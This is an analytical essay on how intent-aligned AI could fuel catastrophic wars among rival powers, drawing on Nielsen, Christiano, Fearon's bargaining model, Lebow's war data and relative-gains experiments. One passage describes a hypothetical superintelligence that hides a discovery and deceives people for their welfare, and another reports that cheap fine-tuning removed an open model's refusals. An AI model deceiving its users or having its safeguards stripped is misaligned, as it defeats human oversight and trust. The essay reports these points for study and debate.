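# Catastrophic conflict between people with powerful technology: relative power, revenge and the enforcement of norms

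## The concern and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to disaster even if it does exactly what its users want, because they may use it against one another. Suppose that five governments and a few private groups each have an AI that designs weapons, runs factories, plans campaigns and always obeys its owner. A patrol from one country kills forty villagers in a valley across a disputed border. The villagers' government wants the officers to stand trial, but the other government refuses to be seen backing down. A religious movement with followers in both countries declares the valley holy and orders everyone else to leave. Each party asks its AI how to prevail and receives an excellent plan. Within a year, several hundred million people are dead, most of them far from the valley.

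The concern involves *empowered* actors, meaning people, groups, firms or states that technology enables to do far more good or harm than they could before. Their world is *multipolar*: several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses *catastrophic* for events that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without directly causing extinction. An existential disaster would end humanity. The distinction is not sharp, since a catastrophe could set off wars or a collapse of infrastructure that lead to extinction.

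*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and *superintelligence* (ASI) far exceeds them. Nielsen assumes superintelligence throughout, but the story of the valley requires only AI good enough to change what its owners can do to each other.

The people in the story are also *unwise*. It is easy to call anyone whose politics one dislikes unwise, so the word needs a definite meaning. People act unwisely when they are surer of winning than the evidence allows, when they count this year's gains and ignore the losses of the next ten, or when they choose a fight whose harm will fall on other people. They also act unwisely when they have never asked why they want what they are fighting for. For example, a leader may sincerely describe as justice what is mostly wounded pride. People can have these failings without being cruel. Neighbours who go to court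 over a hedge often show several of them, but the worst result is usually legal fees, because the means they use can do little harm.

### Obedience and good values

Much AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people want. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this *intent alignment* in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill, so an AI that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned, even if H prefers oranges. Christiano says that the definition covers only whether an AI tries to do the right thing, and he treats finding out which thing is right as a separate problem.

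The definition, then, doesn't depend on whether H ought to want what H wants. An AI that helps H ruin a neighbour meets it as well as one that helps H draft a will. Christiano admits that "what H wants" is itself unclear. A man in a rage may want revenge at night and something else by morning. An AI that delayed until morning might be serving him better or disobeying him, depending on which wish counts as what he really wants. But if he still wants revenge in the morning, an intent-aligned AI will help him get it.

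*Value alignment* would be a stronger property. A value-aligned AI acts on good values even when its user does not, so it would refuse to help with the war over the valley. But people would struggle to agree on those values. *Alignment is confinement* (2025), a blog post written in reply to Nielsen, describes a superintelligence that maximises a social welfare function, a rule that scores every outcome by how good it is for people overall. If this AI calculated that a new discovery would lead to mass death once people knew of it, it would hide the discovery and might deceive people to keep them from making it themselves. On this account, humans would end up as well-kept pets. That conclusion seems to depend on the AI maximising a single score. An AI that only refused to help with mass killing, and otherwise did as its users asked, would confine people very little. However, it would stop a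 war only if all the warring parties had AI of that kind.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd fears that as the number of obedient AGIs grows, whoever attacks first would have an advantage. He still expects the people in charge of AI projects to choose obedient AGIs, because they like power and, by definition, prefer their own values to an average of everyone's.

If he is right, conflicts between owners will become conflicts between their machines. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey with several dozen contributors, state more generally that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict when the actors' interests diverge. Two lawyers can each serve a client perfectly while the clients ruin each other. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a post on the Effective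 Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that solving intent alignment first could raise the risk of existential disaster. It proposes aligning AI with values that a society has settled on democratically. That would help with conflicts within the society, but it would do less to prevent conflicts between two democracies that had settled on different values.

### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen makes the fullest case for looking past obedience, in an essay written for a talk in April 2025 and expanded that June with replies to critics. Deep understanding of how the world works can be used for good or harm, and he thinks nobody can have only the good uses. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI that speeds up science would speed up both kinds of discovery, and might quickly find things that would have taken people centuries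 to find, or that they would never have found. These might include what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could kill nearly everyone and is cheap and easy enough for many people to use. Nobody knows whether one exists, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that one does.

Developers train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen does not expect those refusals to hold everywhere. Armed forces and many of the people who publish models openly are unlikely to accept an AI that keeps truths from them. Removing the refusals is also cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an existing open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. He thinks it will always be easier to build a system that doesn't separate safe truths from dangerous ones, because understanding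 reality is a simple goal that can be checked against the world, while people have to agree on where the line between safe and dangerous lies and keep redrawing it.

Nielsen worries less about the few people who want to end the world than about the many who only want power over others. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had drawn more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, belongs to the first group. It made and released sarin gas, and some of its members were trying to bring about the apocalypse. A sceptic can answer that police and intelligence services need only watch such people, but the desire for power is much more widespread. Nielsen finds it in everyday behaviour and in colonial conquest, where the conquerors often destroyed whole peoples out of indifference, because they were in the way. As knowledge yields more power, people with that desire will compete for it, and the competition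 will push them towards means that can kill on a vast scale. He concludes that the danger lies in the power the machines confer, whether people or out-of-control machines wield it.

The argument depends heavily on the step from wanting power to causing ruin, which is its least secure part. People who want to rule need something left to rule, so threats can deter a government that wants to come first, though not a cultist who longs for the end. Widening the worry from the few who want ruin to the many who want dominance therefore adds many dangerous actors, but ones who are easier to restrain. The argument also needs a reason why parties who would all lose by a war would fight it, and Nielsen says little about that. He expects that, unless one organisation comes to dominate everyone, several parties will build superintelligence and some of their aims will clash. He thinks this is a recipe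 for disaster without forms of government that hardly exist today.

He also concludes that work on alignment may increase the danger, which has annoyed people who do that work. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed as a product, and that success helped to start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, objected that if a single superintelligence ends up in charge, then alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment is *a* goal, subordinate to safety, and one that companies will pay for anyway because customers want it. Byrnes's objection is strongest if there is only one ruler. If several powers face each other, alignment may still be necessary, but it does not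 settle the quarrel over the valley.

### Whether institutions can keep up

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response is that even if dangerous technologies appear and aligning individual systems does little to stop them, people will deal with them in other ways, as they always have. AI can help governments control the equipment that makes biological material, laboratories screen the genetic sequences that customers order, and investigators look for plotters. People let innovation go ahead and fix problems as they come. Leaded petrol and asbestos were hard cases, but for each of those, existing institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of other inventions. The sceptic can also cite the treaties that protected the ozone layer and limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Somebody in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day command a thousand times as much destructive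 power would have expected ruin, but people developed the rule of law and the separation of powers.

Nielsen answers that fixing problems as they come works when they arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt, but sometimes they arrive too fast. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and chaired the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also points out that defence need not be as easy as attack. His example is fire, which anyone can start for nothing. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

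Leahy's mistake about the atomic bomb shows that a senior, well-informed official can fail to foresee a technological leap even while his own government is making it. It does not show that institutions fail after such a leap, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature only in 1968, twenty-three years after the first explosion, and very few states had the weapon during those years. The sceptic's case requires that institutions either have that much time again or work much faster.

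A small test of the question came in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with its rival OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. This is close to Nielsen's picture of a dangerous truth that any mind able to see it could find, and the two companies found it within months of each other. Their response was closer to the sceptic's picture. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government, which urged a faster move to newer standards that do not share them. The companies also rescheduled their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that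 they will not publish their methods.

That supports the sceptic's view, though the case was a favourable one because the finders wanted to help and the replacement standards already existed. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves say that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

### How this danger differs from others

Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, surveys the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears, with some 50 million inhabitants more capable than any Nobel laureate, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use its people to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country of this kind could wreck the economy, or change the world so fast that it caused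 other harm. Amodei imagines only one such country. The danger in the story of the valley arises when there are several, each obedient to a different master, and most of the masters are ordinary governments and movements with no plan to destroy or conquer the world.

Catastrophic conflict between people differs from an AI escaping control because the machines follow human orders. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the chance of an escape but does not reconcile the people who give the orders.

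Accidents are different because nobody chose the harm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, to which trading programs contributed, markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, according to Nielsen. Hammond and colleagues make a related distinction for AI agents. They call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Better engineering and communication can greatly reduce miscoordination, but they help less with conflict, where the parties may understand one another perfectly well. The distinction is less clear when an accident starts a quarrel, as would have happened if the patrol had crossed the border by mistake, but from then on people choose how to respond.

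The last related concern is that one ruler could seize all power. People who fear this will want powerful AI to be in many hands, but people who fear war among its many holders will hesitate to spread it that widely. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum about worlds with one dominant AI and worlds with several, argues that with several superintelligences, humanity might survive even if some were hostile, as long as enough were aligned. But humanity might also become a civilian casualty of long wars between them, even if many were aligned. The two dangers can also occur together, since a bid for supremacy could start such a war.

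Nielsen stresses the widespread desire for power over others, but the quarrel over the valley also involved other motives. One government was protecting its rank in the eyes of others, which people value both for itself and for what it brings. The villagers' government wanted punishment, and people often want a wrongdoer to suffer even if that prevents nothing. The religious movement wanted others to live by its rules, including people whose way of life did its members no harm.

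## Why rivals usually settle, and what makes them fight

The war over the valley left every party worse off than almost any division of the land would have. Most quarrels between states end long before war. In *The five reasons wars happen* (2022), the economist Christopher Blattman lists crises in the years before 1914 that did not lead to a general European war, although much the same leaders were in charge as when war came. Britain and France confronted each other over an outpost in Sudan, Austria seized Bosnia, and the Balkan states fought two wars. Blattman warns that people who study only the wars that happened will blame bumbling leaders, old hatreds and large armies, which are also common in disputes that end peacefully.

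### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, stated precisely why war is puzzling. War destroys lives and wealth, so the two sides have less to share after it than before. They could agree in advance on whatever division they expect the war to produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed, yet some still fight.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory that they can split in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also inflicts losses worth a on A and b on B, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − a to A, so A will accept any peaceful share at least that large. War is worth 1 − p − b to B. If A takes a share x, B keeps 1 − x, which is at least as good for B as war as long as x is no more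 than p + b. Both sides will therefore accept any division that gives A between p − a and p + b. These divisions make up the *bargaining range*, and its width is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

Let p be 0.6, and let a and b both be 0.1. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and fighting destroys the remaining 0.2. A will accept 0.5 or more, and B will concede up to 0.7. If they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, each gets 0.1 more than it could expect from war. If A were much stronger, with a 0.8 chance of winning, both would accept any deal that gave A between 0.7 and 0.9. B would get less, but both sides would still prefer a deal to war.

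Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. If two states care little about a barren island, the costs of fighting over it are high in this sense, even if the war would kill few soldiers. The costs include only harm that the decision-makers care about. Most of those who died in the war over the valley lived far away, and the prospect of their deaths would have widened the range of settlements both sides would accept only if at least one decision-maker cared about them.

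The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side can be a gambler who would rather have an even chance of everything than half for certain. And they must be able to divide the prize. Fearon finds none of these very demanding, though he thinks Hitler may have been such a gambler. He is also dissatisfied with the common explanation that states fight because no world government stops them. That explains why they can fight, but not why they would choose to when a deal would leave both better off.

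### Secrets and bluff

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance of victory at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.7. A still wants at least 0.5, but B now expects 0.6 from a war and will concede only 0.4, so no division satisfies both. Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, perhaps about its weapons, its plans or what its allies will do. Both would gain by sharing what they know, since they could then find a division that both prefer to war. But each also wants a better deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate.

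In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin because Russia would have given the same warning even if it planned to back down. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor hid how strongly Germany supported Austria, to avoid making Germany look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder.

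A warning is more convincing if a bluffer would not dare to give it. States therefore mobilise troops, sign alliances or make public promises that would embarrass them if they backed down. Some of these steps are dangerous, so a rational state may raise the risk of war to prove that it is willing to fight one.

Even a state that knows the military balance perfectly may knowingly risk war if it doesn't know how much its rival minds fighting. In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.6. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B concedes in either case. If A demands 0.9, B concedes if its cost is 0.3 and otherwise fights, in which case A can expect only 0.5. The larger demand brings A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is better than 0.7, so A accepts a 40 per cent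 risk of war. Neither side has made a mistake. Fearon shows that this happens under very broad conditions, provided that A's own costs are not too large.

Secrecy can be as harmful as bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It repeatedly offered a compromise, which Russia refused because it thought Japan would have to settle for less. Japan could not persuade the Russians just by announcing how good its forces were, because they had no reason to believe it.

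But nearly every dispute involves secrets and reasons to lie, and most disputes stay peaceful. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The example above is similar, since the same demand leads to peace six times in ten. If the paper is right, Blattman's comparison of wars with near misses can show what raises the odds of war, but it will never fully separate the wars from the near misses.

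### Promises nobody can enforce

Two sides may know all the facts, find a division they both like and still fight, because one cannot trust the other to keep to it later. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. Typically, one side is growing stronger and will want better terms when it is more powerful. It would promise now to keep its demands moderate, but nobody could enforce the promise.

A range from 0.5 to 0.7 also doesn't help if one side must have the whole prize, as with a throne. Fearon thinks this rarely prevents a deal, because states can compensate the loser with money or with concessions elsewhere. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A lottery that gave A the prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is again 0.1 more than war for each. Powell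 (2006) argues that indivisible goods are really a commitment problem. The lottery helps to show why, since the loser would have to give up the prize and might prefer to fight. The movement that held the valley holy might have rejected a lottery from the start, since some people refuse to trade what they hold sacred for anything.

### Leaders, mistakes and glory

Fearon deliberately left out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm, though he considers the second kind very important in practice. Blattman includes both. He keeps uncertainty and commitment problems as causes of war and adds unaccountable leaders, misperception, and goals such as glory or freedom for which people will accept the losses of war.

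In the model, a ruler's indifference to his own soldiers narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but does not eliminate it. Suppose that A's ruler feels only a tenth of his country's costs, so that a falls from 0.1 to 0.01. He now wants at least 0.59, but B will still concede up to 0.7, so the range has shrunk by almost half, to 0.11. He will refuse every deal only if he also expects some benefit from the fighting itself, such as glory, that is worth more to him than 0.11. Indifference makes war more likely mainly because the other causes of war can more easily eliminate a smaller range.

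Blattman finds several of these causes at work in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Vladimir Putin did not have to weigh the interests of his soldiers, wanted a glorious legacy and had advisers who kept bad news from him. He also could not be sure how united the West would be, how well Ukraine would resist or even how good his own army was. Ukraine was acquiring drones and missiles, which may have made 2022 look like the last good moment to attack. The Ukrainians refused to accept serious limits on their sovereignty, although at first they seemed much weaker. Blattman regards the concentration of power in Putin as the root cause, because unchecked power makes all five problems worse.

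Wisdom would help with some of these causes more than others. Misperception is a failure of wisdom. A ruler who sends others to die for his own glory may calculate perfectly, but he is still unwise. People who fight for their independence may understand exactly what they are risking, and valuing something more than safety does not make them foolish. Bluff and commitment problems can lead anyone to fight, because even two patient, well-informed and decent governments would have reasons to hide their weaknesses, and neither could prove that it would keep its word in ten years' time.

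### What states have fought for

Judging how much folly has mattered requires looking at past wars. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), listed the wars between states since 1648 that killed more than 1,000 people and involved at least one great or rising power. These were 94 of the roughly 150 interstate wars in that period. He then used historians' work to decide who started each war and why.

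| Initiator's motive | Wars | What Lebow counts |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | The wish to improve a state's rank among other states |
| Security | 19 | Fear for territory, independence or the regime |
| Revenge | 11 | Almost always an attempt to regain lost territory |
| Material interest | 8 | The wish for wealth |
| Other | 7 | Domestic politics, colonial rebellions, Hitler's wars of aggression and others |

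The figures add up to 107 because some wars had more than one motive. Standing was therefore a motive in about two-thirds of the wars, but not always the only one.

Lebow tried to bias the coding against his own thesis. He defined security broadly and preferred other motives to standing wherever he could. He counts the First World War under both security and standing, although he believes standing mattered more. He counts Japan's 1941 attack on the United States under security because an oil embargo had made Japan's leaders desperate, even though the embargo was a response to Japan's own bid to dominate Asia. But he records only the motives of states that start wars, and states under attack are usually fighting for their security. He concedes that this choice partly explains the low figure for security.

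Eric Moody, in a review of Lebow's book *Why Nations Fight*, doubts that anyone can establish from secondary sources why rulers fought centuries ago. He also questions Lebow's view that he needs no tests of statistical significance because his list contains every relevant war. Such tests would not fix the first problem, because if historians tend to overstate the pride of kings, the error will affect the whole list. Christopher Coker, in *Why Nations Fight by Richard Ned Lebow* (2011), largely admires the book but objects that a nuclear war could begin through a malfunction, without any motive. In 1983 a Soviet computer wrongly indicated an American attack, and in 2010 fifty American nuclear missiles stopped responding to commands for a few hours.

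Blattman's warning applies here too, because Lebow's list contains no disputes that ended peacefully. If leaders care about standing in most of their disputes, finding that motive in most wars does not show that it makes war more likely. A motive also does not explain why the two sides failed to reach a deal, unless the initiator could get what it wanted only by fighting. This may often have been true of standing. Lebow argues that for most of the period, military success was the main way to become a great power, and a peaceful settlement could not have provided a victory.

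Lebow himself thinks Fearon's approach is mistaken. He argues that leaders often have the information they need but ignore it because they have already decided that they must succeed. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) examines 88 uses of force since 1945 and finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. He also cites the poor record of initiators, who won 46 times and lost 45 in the older data. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, since leaders who correctly judged their chances to be even would also lose half the time, and Japan's leaders went to war in 1904 on such odds. The largest wars support him better. Nine of the wars drew in most of the great powers, and the initiators lost eight of them. In six, they had expected a short war against a weaker state and misjudged who would come to its aid. Misjudgement therefore matters most where the danger is catastrophe,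 since these nine wars account for about 90 per cent of the casualties in wars involving great powers.

### Lebow's forecast and the wars of 2022 to 2026

In 2010 Lebow predicted that wars between great and rising powers would "decline precipitously", because war no longer brought leaders what they wanted. Trade had become a better route to wealth, and countries such as Germany and Japan were seeking status peacefully. In *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, Lebow (2013) extended the forecast to all wars involving a great or rising power. He suggested that by 2030 people might see the 2003 invasion of Iraq as the moment when unilateral force lost its legitimacy.

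The narrower forecast has held so far, since no two great powers went to war with each other between 2022 and 2026, but that is weak evidence. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that such wars have broken out about twice a century over the past 500 years. At that rate, there would be a 20 per cent chance of eighty years without one, so the peace since 1945 may be partly luck.

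The broader forecast has done badly. Russia's war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), an annual summary from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reports that the war was eight months old in early November and that the latest talks, through Qatari mediators, had produced altered proposals but no breakthrough. Lebow's list of 94 wars in about 360 years implies an average of 1.3 in any five years, and at least two began between 2022 and 2026. Five years is a short period, and starting it with the invasion of Ukraine makes the count look worse. Even if such wars had become half as frequent, two or more would begin in about one five-year period in seven, so the count doesn't rule out a decline, but it shows no sign of a sharp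 one.

Smaller conflicts have also become more common. The Uppsala researchers counted two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since their records began in 1946. WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* lists fighting between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan among the eight. The counts include conflicts that killed fewer than 1,000 people and involved no great power, so the rise does not directly test Lebow's forecast.

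Lebow himself has become less sure. In the 2025 book, which he finished before the war of 2026, he writes that the pessimists will have been right if the wars in Ukraine and Gaza begin a more violent decade. He still believes that war no longer raises a country's standing, but he thinks the great powers have been among the last to learn this. His account of motives still holds, but it is much less reassuring, because a leader who wrongly believes that a victory will raise his country's rank has the same reason to fight as one who is right.

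## Wanting to be ahead of others

A government may want to be stronger than its neighbour because it fears the neighbour, or simply because it wants to come first. Either motive can lead it to build the same missiles, but only a frightened government would stop if it could be sure that nobody would ever attack it. Leaders themselves may not know whether they want safety or rank. The government that refused to back down over the valley, for example, may also have feared that if it gave way once, other countries would make more demands.

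### The bargaining range when rank matters

In the earlier bargaining model, each side cared only about its own share of the prize. Suppose instead that each side cares about its own payoff minus k times the other's. If k is 0, this is the same as the earlier model, and if k is 1, each side cares only about how far ahead or behind it is.

A now values a peaceful share of x at x − k(1 − x). War leaves A with p − a and B with 1 − p − b on average, so A values war at p − a − k(1 − p − b). A will therefore accept any x of at least p − (a − kb)/(1 + k). By the same reasoning, B will concede up to p + (b − ka)/(1 + k). The bargaining range between these limits has a width of (a + b)(1 − k)/(1 + k).

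With p at 0.6 and both costs at 0.1, as before, the limits are:

| k | A accepts at least | B concedes up to | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The range shrinks for two reasons. Each side now counts the rival's losses in a war as a gain, which offsets part of its own losses. A concession also hurts more, because it makes the rival richer as well as making the side that concedes poorer.

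When k is 1, no split leaves both sides better off than war. Peace still saves the 0.2 that a war would destroy, but if each side ends up 0.1 richer, the gap between them is unchanged and neither thinks it has gained. Both are indifferent between fighting and a 60–40 split, so a little overconfidence on either side is enough to start a war. If k is above 1, both prefer to fight. *Rationalist Theories of War*, a university lecture, points out that if states went to war because they liked fighting, nobody would need to ask why they failed to reach a deal. The same is true of two rivals who would each accept losses to see the other ruined.

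But it takes two such rivals to eliminate the range. If A's k is 1 while B cares only about its own share, A demands at least 0.6 and B still concedes up to 0.7, so half the range survives. The most B can hope to keep falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A reputation for caring about rank can therefore benefit A, which gives A a reason to exaggerate how much it cares.

The result also depends on which formula one uses. Suppose each side values an outcome at its own payoff plus k times its lead over the rival, where the lead is negative if it is behind. The range is then (a + b)/(1 + 2k), which is 0.067 when k is 1. It stays above zero however large k is, because each side always gives its own payoff more weight than the rival's. Rivalry alone rules out every deal only if neither side values the two becoming richer together.

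### When states refuse a deal that enriches both

So far the two sides have been dividing something that already exists, but states can also create new wealth together, through trade or shared research. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about why states sometimes decline to do so. Liberal institutionalists hold that states mostly want to be better off, and that international institutions can help them cooperate even though no world government enforces their agreements. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied for the rival "realist" school that they misunderstand how the lack of a world government makes states less willing to cooperate. Realists hold that a state has to consider what its partner will do with the gains, because a partner that gains more may become a more dangerous enemy.

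Suppose two governments, A and B, could share a new way of making computer chips, worth 10 to A and 12 to B. If k is 0.5, A values the deal at 10 − (0.5 × 12) = 4 and accepts. If k is 0.9, A values it at 10 − (0.9 × 12) = −0.8 and refuses, even though the deal would make it richer. But B could pay A 1, so that each gained 11, and both would accept at any k below 1. So the deal fails only if something also prevents B from compensating A. That could easily happen if B's extra gain were military knowledge, which money might not offset.

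None of this explains why k should be high or low. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple model to trace the dispute to the constraints states face, where earlier writers had usually traced it to different assumptions about what states want. If a partner would lose little by using force, it can use its larger gains to conquer the state, so even a state that cares only about its own welfare will refuse the deal. If the partner would lose too much for war to be worth fighting, the state can let it gain more. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, concludes from Powell's work that scholars have mistaken an effect for a cause, because how much a state worries about its partner's gains depends on how secure the state is.

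Miller also criticises the standard argument for cooperation, which relies on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In Miller's version, each player loses 15 over three rounds of mutual betrayal but only 3 over three rounds of cooperation, so players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. But if one player can eliminate the other in the first round, that player has no later rounds to worry about.

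In the talk *Risks From Great-Power Competition*, Nedal, who teaches nuclear politics, concludes that urging governments to think further ahead might make them less cooperative if they fear that a rival could exploit any advantage in ways they could never reverse. Governments with this fear focus more on which side gains more, so the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks. Ignoring the next ten years is usually unwise, but a government that thinks hard about them may decide that letting a rival prosper is too dangerous.

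The concern may weaken when there are more than two competitors, as Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). More importantly, Powell's explanation covers only the wish for power as a means to safety. If he is right, ensuring that attackers suffer heavy losses would reduce that wish. It would have much less effect on people who want to be ahead even when nobody threatens them, and experiments suggest there are many such people.

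### Paying to make others poorer

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), the economists Zizzo and Oswald gave people the chance to destroy each other's money. They ran 29 sessions at Warwick University in 1998, each with four people, most of them students. Screens separated the players, and they never learned who the others were. Each player first won or lost money in ten rounds of betting. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet received larger stakes and then a gift, and everyone knew this. After this stage, the favoured players averaged about £11 and the others about £6.

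Each player could then "burn" other people's money by giving up some of their own. Destroying a pound cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session. Nobody could gain money by burning, and nobody could build a reputation in a single round, so a purely selfish player would have burned nothing. Yet 62.5 per cent of the players burned something, and on average they destroyed 48.7 per cent of one another's earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected the burning to stop at a price of 25 pence. Players burned less at that price, but about as many of them still burned something.

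These choices give a rough idea of k. In the formula above, someone will pay 25 pence to destroy a pound only if k is greater than 0.25. If A and B both had a k of 0.25, their bargaining range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.12, which is a substantial loss but still leaves plenty of room for a deal. The formula also fits the behaviour badly. If players differed in how much they minded others' wealth, fewer of them should have burned others' money as the price rose.

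Some players were reacting to unfairness rather than rank. Those who had received no gift destroyed other people's gifts almost pound for pound, but destroyed much less of the money others had won by betting. The players who had received gifts did not make this distinction in the same way. Some apparently expected the others to attack them and wanted to retaliate in advance. One, who had also won the most, wrote that he knew the others would "fry" him, "So I fried them first". This could not have protected him, because it did not stop the others from burning his money. Players may also have burned money partly because the experiment gave them little else to do, and destroying a few pounds is very different from starting a war. Still, they had never met the people whose money they burned and had no quarrel with them.

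Surveys give similar results. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In the first, they would have twice as much as other people. In the second, they would have twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else. Harvard Magazine reported that when the question was about income, 48 per cent chose to be poorer but ahead of others. Suppose a person would earn $50,000 in the first world while others earn $25,000, and $100,000 in the second while others earn $200,000. By the same formula, the person prefers the first world if k is more than about 0.29, which is close to the figure from the burning experiment.

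*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes what such surveys show. It argues that the answers depend on how the survey is designed and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income. For example, a respondent who thinks richer neighbours would push up house prices might choose to be ahead without caring about rank. The objection is fair, but it does not explain the burning experiment, in which people's actual choices lost them money. Together the results suggest that many people will give up some money to keep others down, though few seem willing to do so whatever the cost. However, neither group was bargaining with an old enemy, and k may be much higher between countries that have fought before.

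### Countries that feel underrated

Something similar to what was found among students and university staff seems to happen among states. In *Status Deficits and War*, the political scientist Renshon (2016) measured each country's international status from its place in a network of relations between states. Countries with less status than they might expect were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. States mostly compared themselves with others in their own group, which Renshon identified using software, and a low position within that group mattered particularly to states and their leaders.

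He also found that states that started conflicts gained a good deal of status over the next five and ten years, as did states that won them. This counts against Lebow's belief that war no longer raises a country's standing, although an average over a long period could hide a recent change. Leaders who fight for status may therefore understand their situation quite well.

Unlike Lebow's list of wars, Renshon's evidence can show whether countries that lack status fight more than others do, but it doesn't establish that the lack of status makes them fight. A country that others underrate has often gained power faster than reputation, and growing power could lead to war for other reasons. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Renshon's work, one reviewer, O'Neill, concentrates on the difficulty of telling status from power. Another, Barnhart, concludes that Germany's campaign for world status before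 the First World War was aimed almost entirely at Britain and France. Germany was at war with both by August 1914, so a wish to impress them would have looked much like a wish to be safe from them.

### Whether abundance would end the rivalry

If AI made nearly everything cheap, people would seem to have less to fight over. Some writers on AI argue that generosity would also require almost no sacrifice. The owner of an obedient superintelligence could make everyone comfortable by asking it to, so he would need only slightly more kindness than malice. Even the most powerful rulers of the past had to worry about losing power and dying painfully, but an owner whom nobody could threaten would not.

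Critics reply that if powerful people could help others without sacrifice, they could also be cruel without sacrifice. Powerful people want to dominate others as well as help them, and the critics expect the desire to dominate to be stronger when the gap in power is wide enough. They point to Robespierre, and to regimes that were far more brutal than their own interests required. Optimists can answer that rich countries already support many people whose work nobody needs, including prisoners. But those people live under laws that their rulers cannot easily ignore, so their treatment is weak evidence of how the owners of powerful technology would act if nobody could hold them to account.

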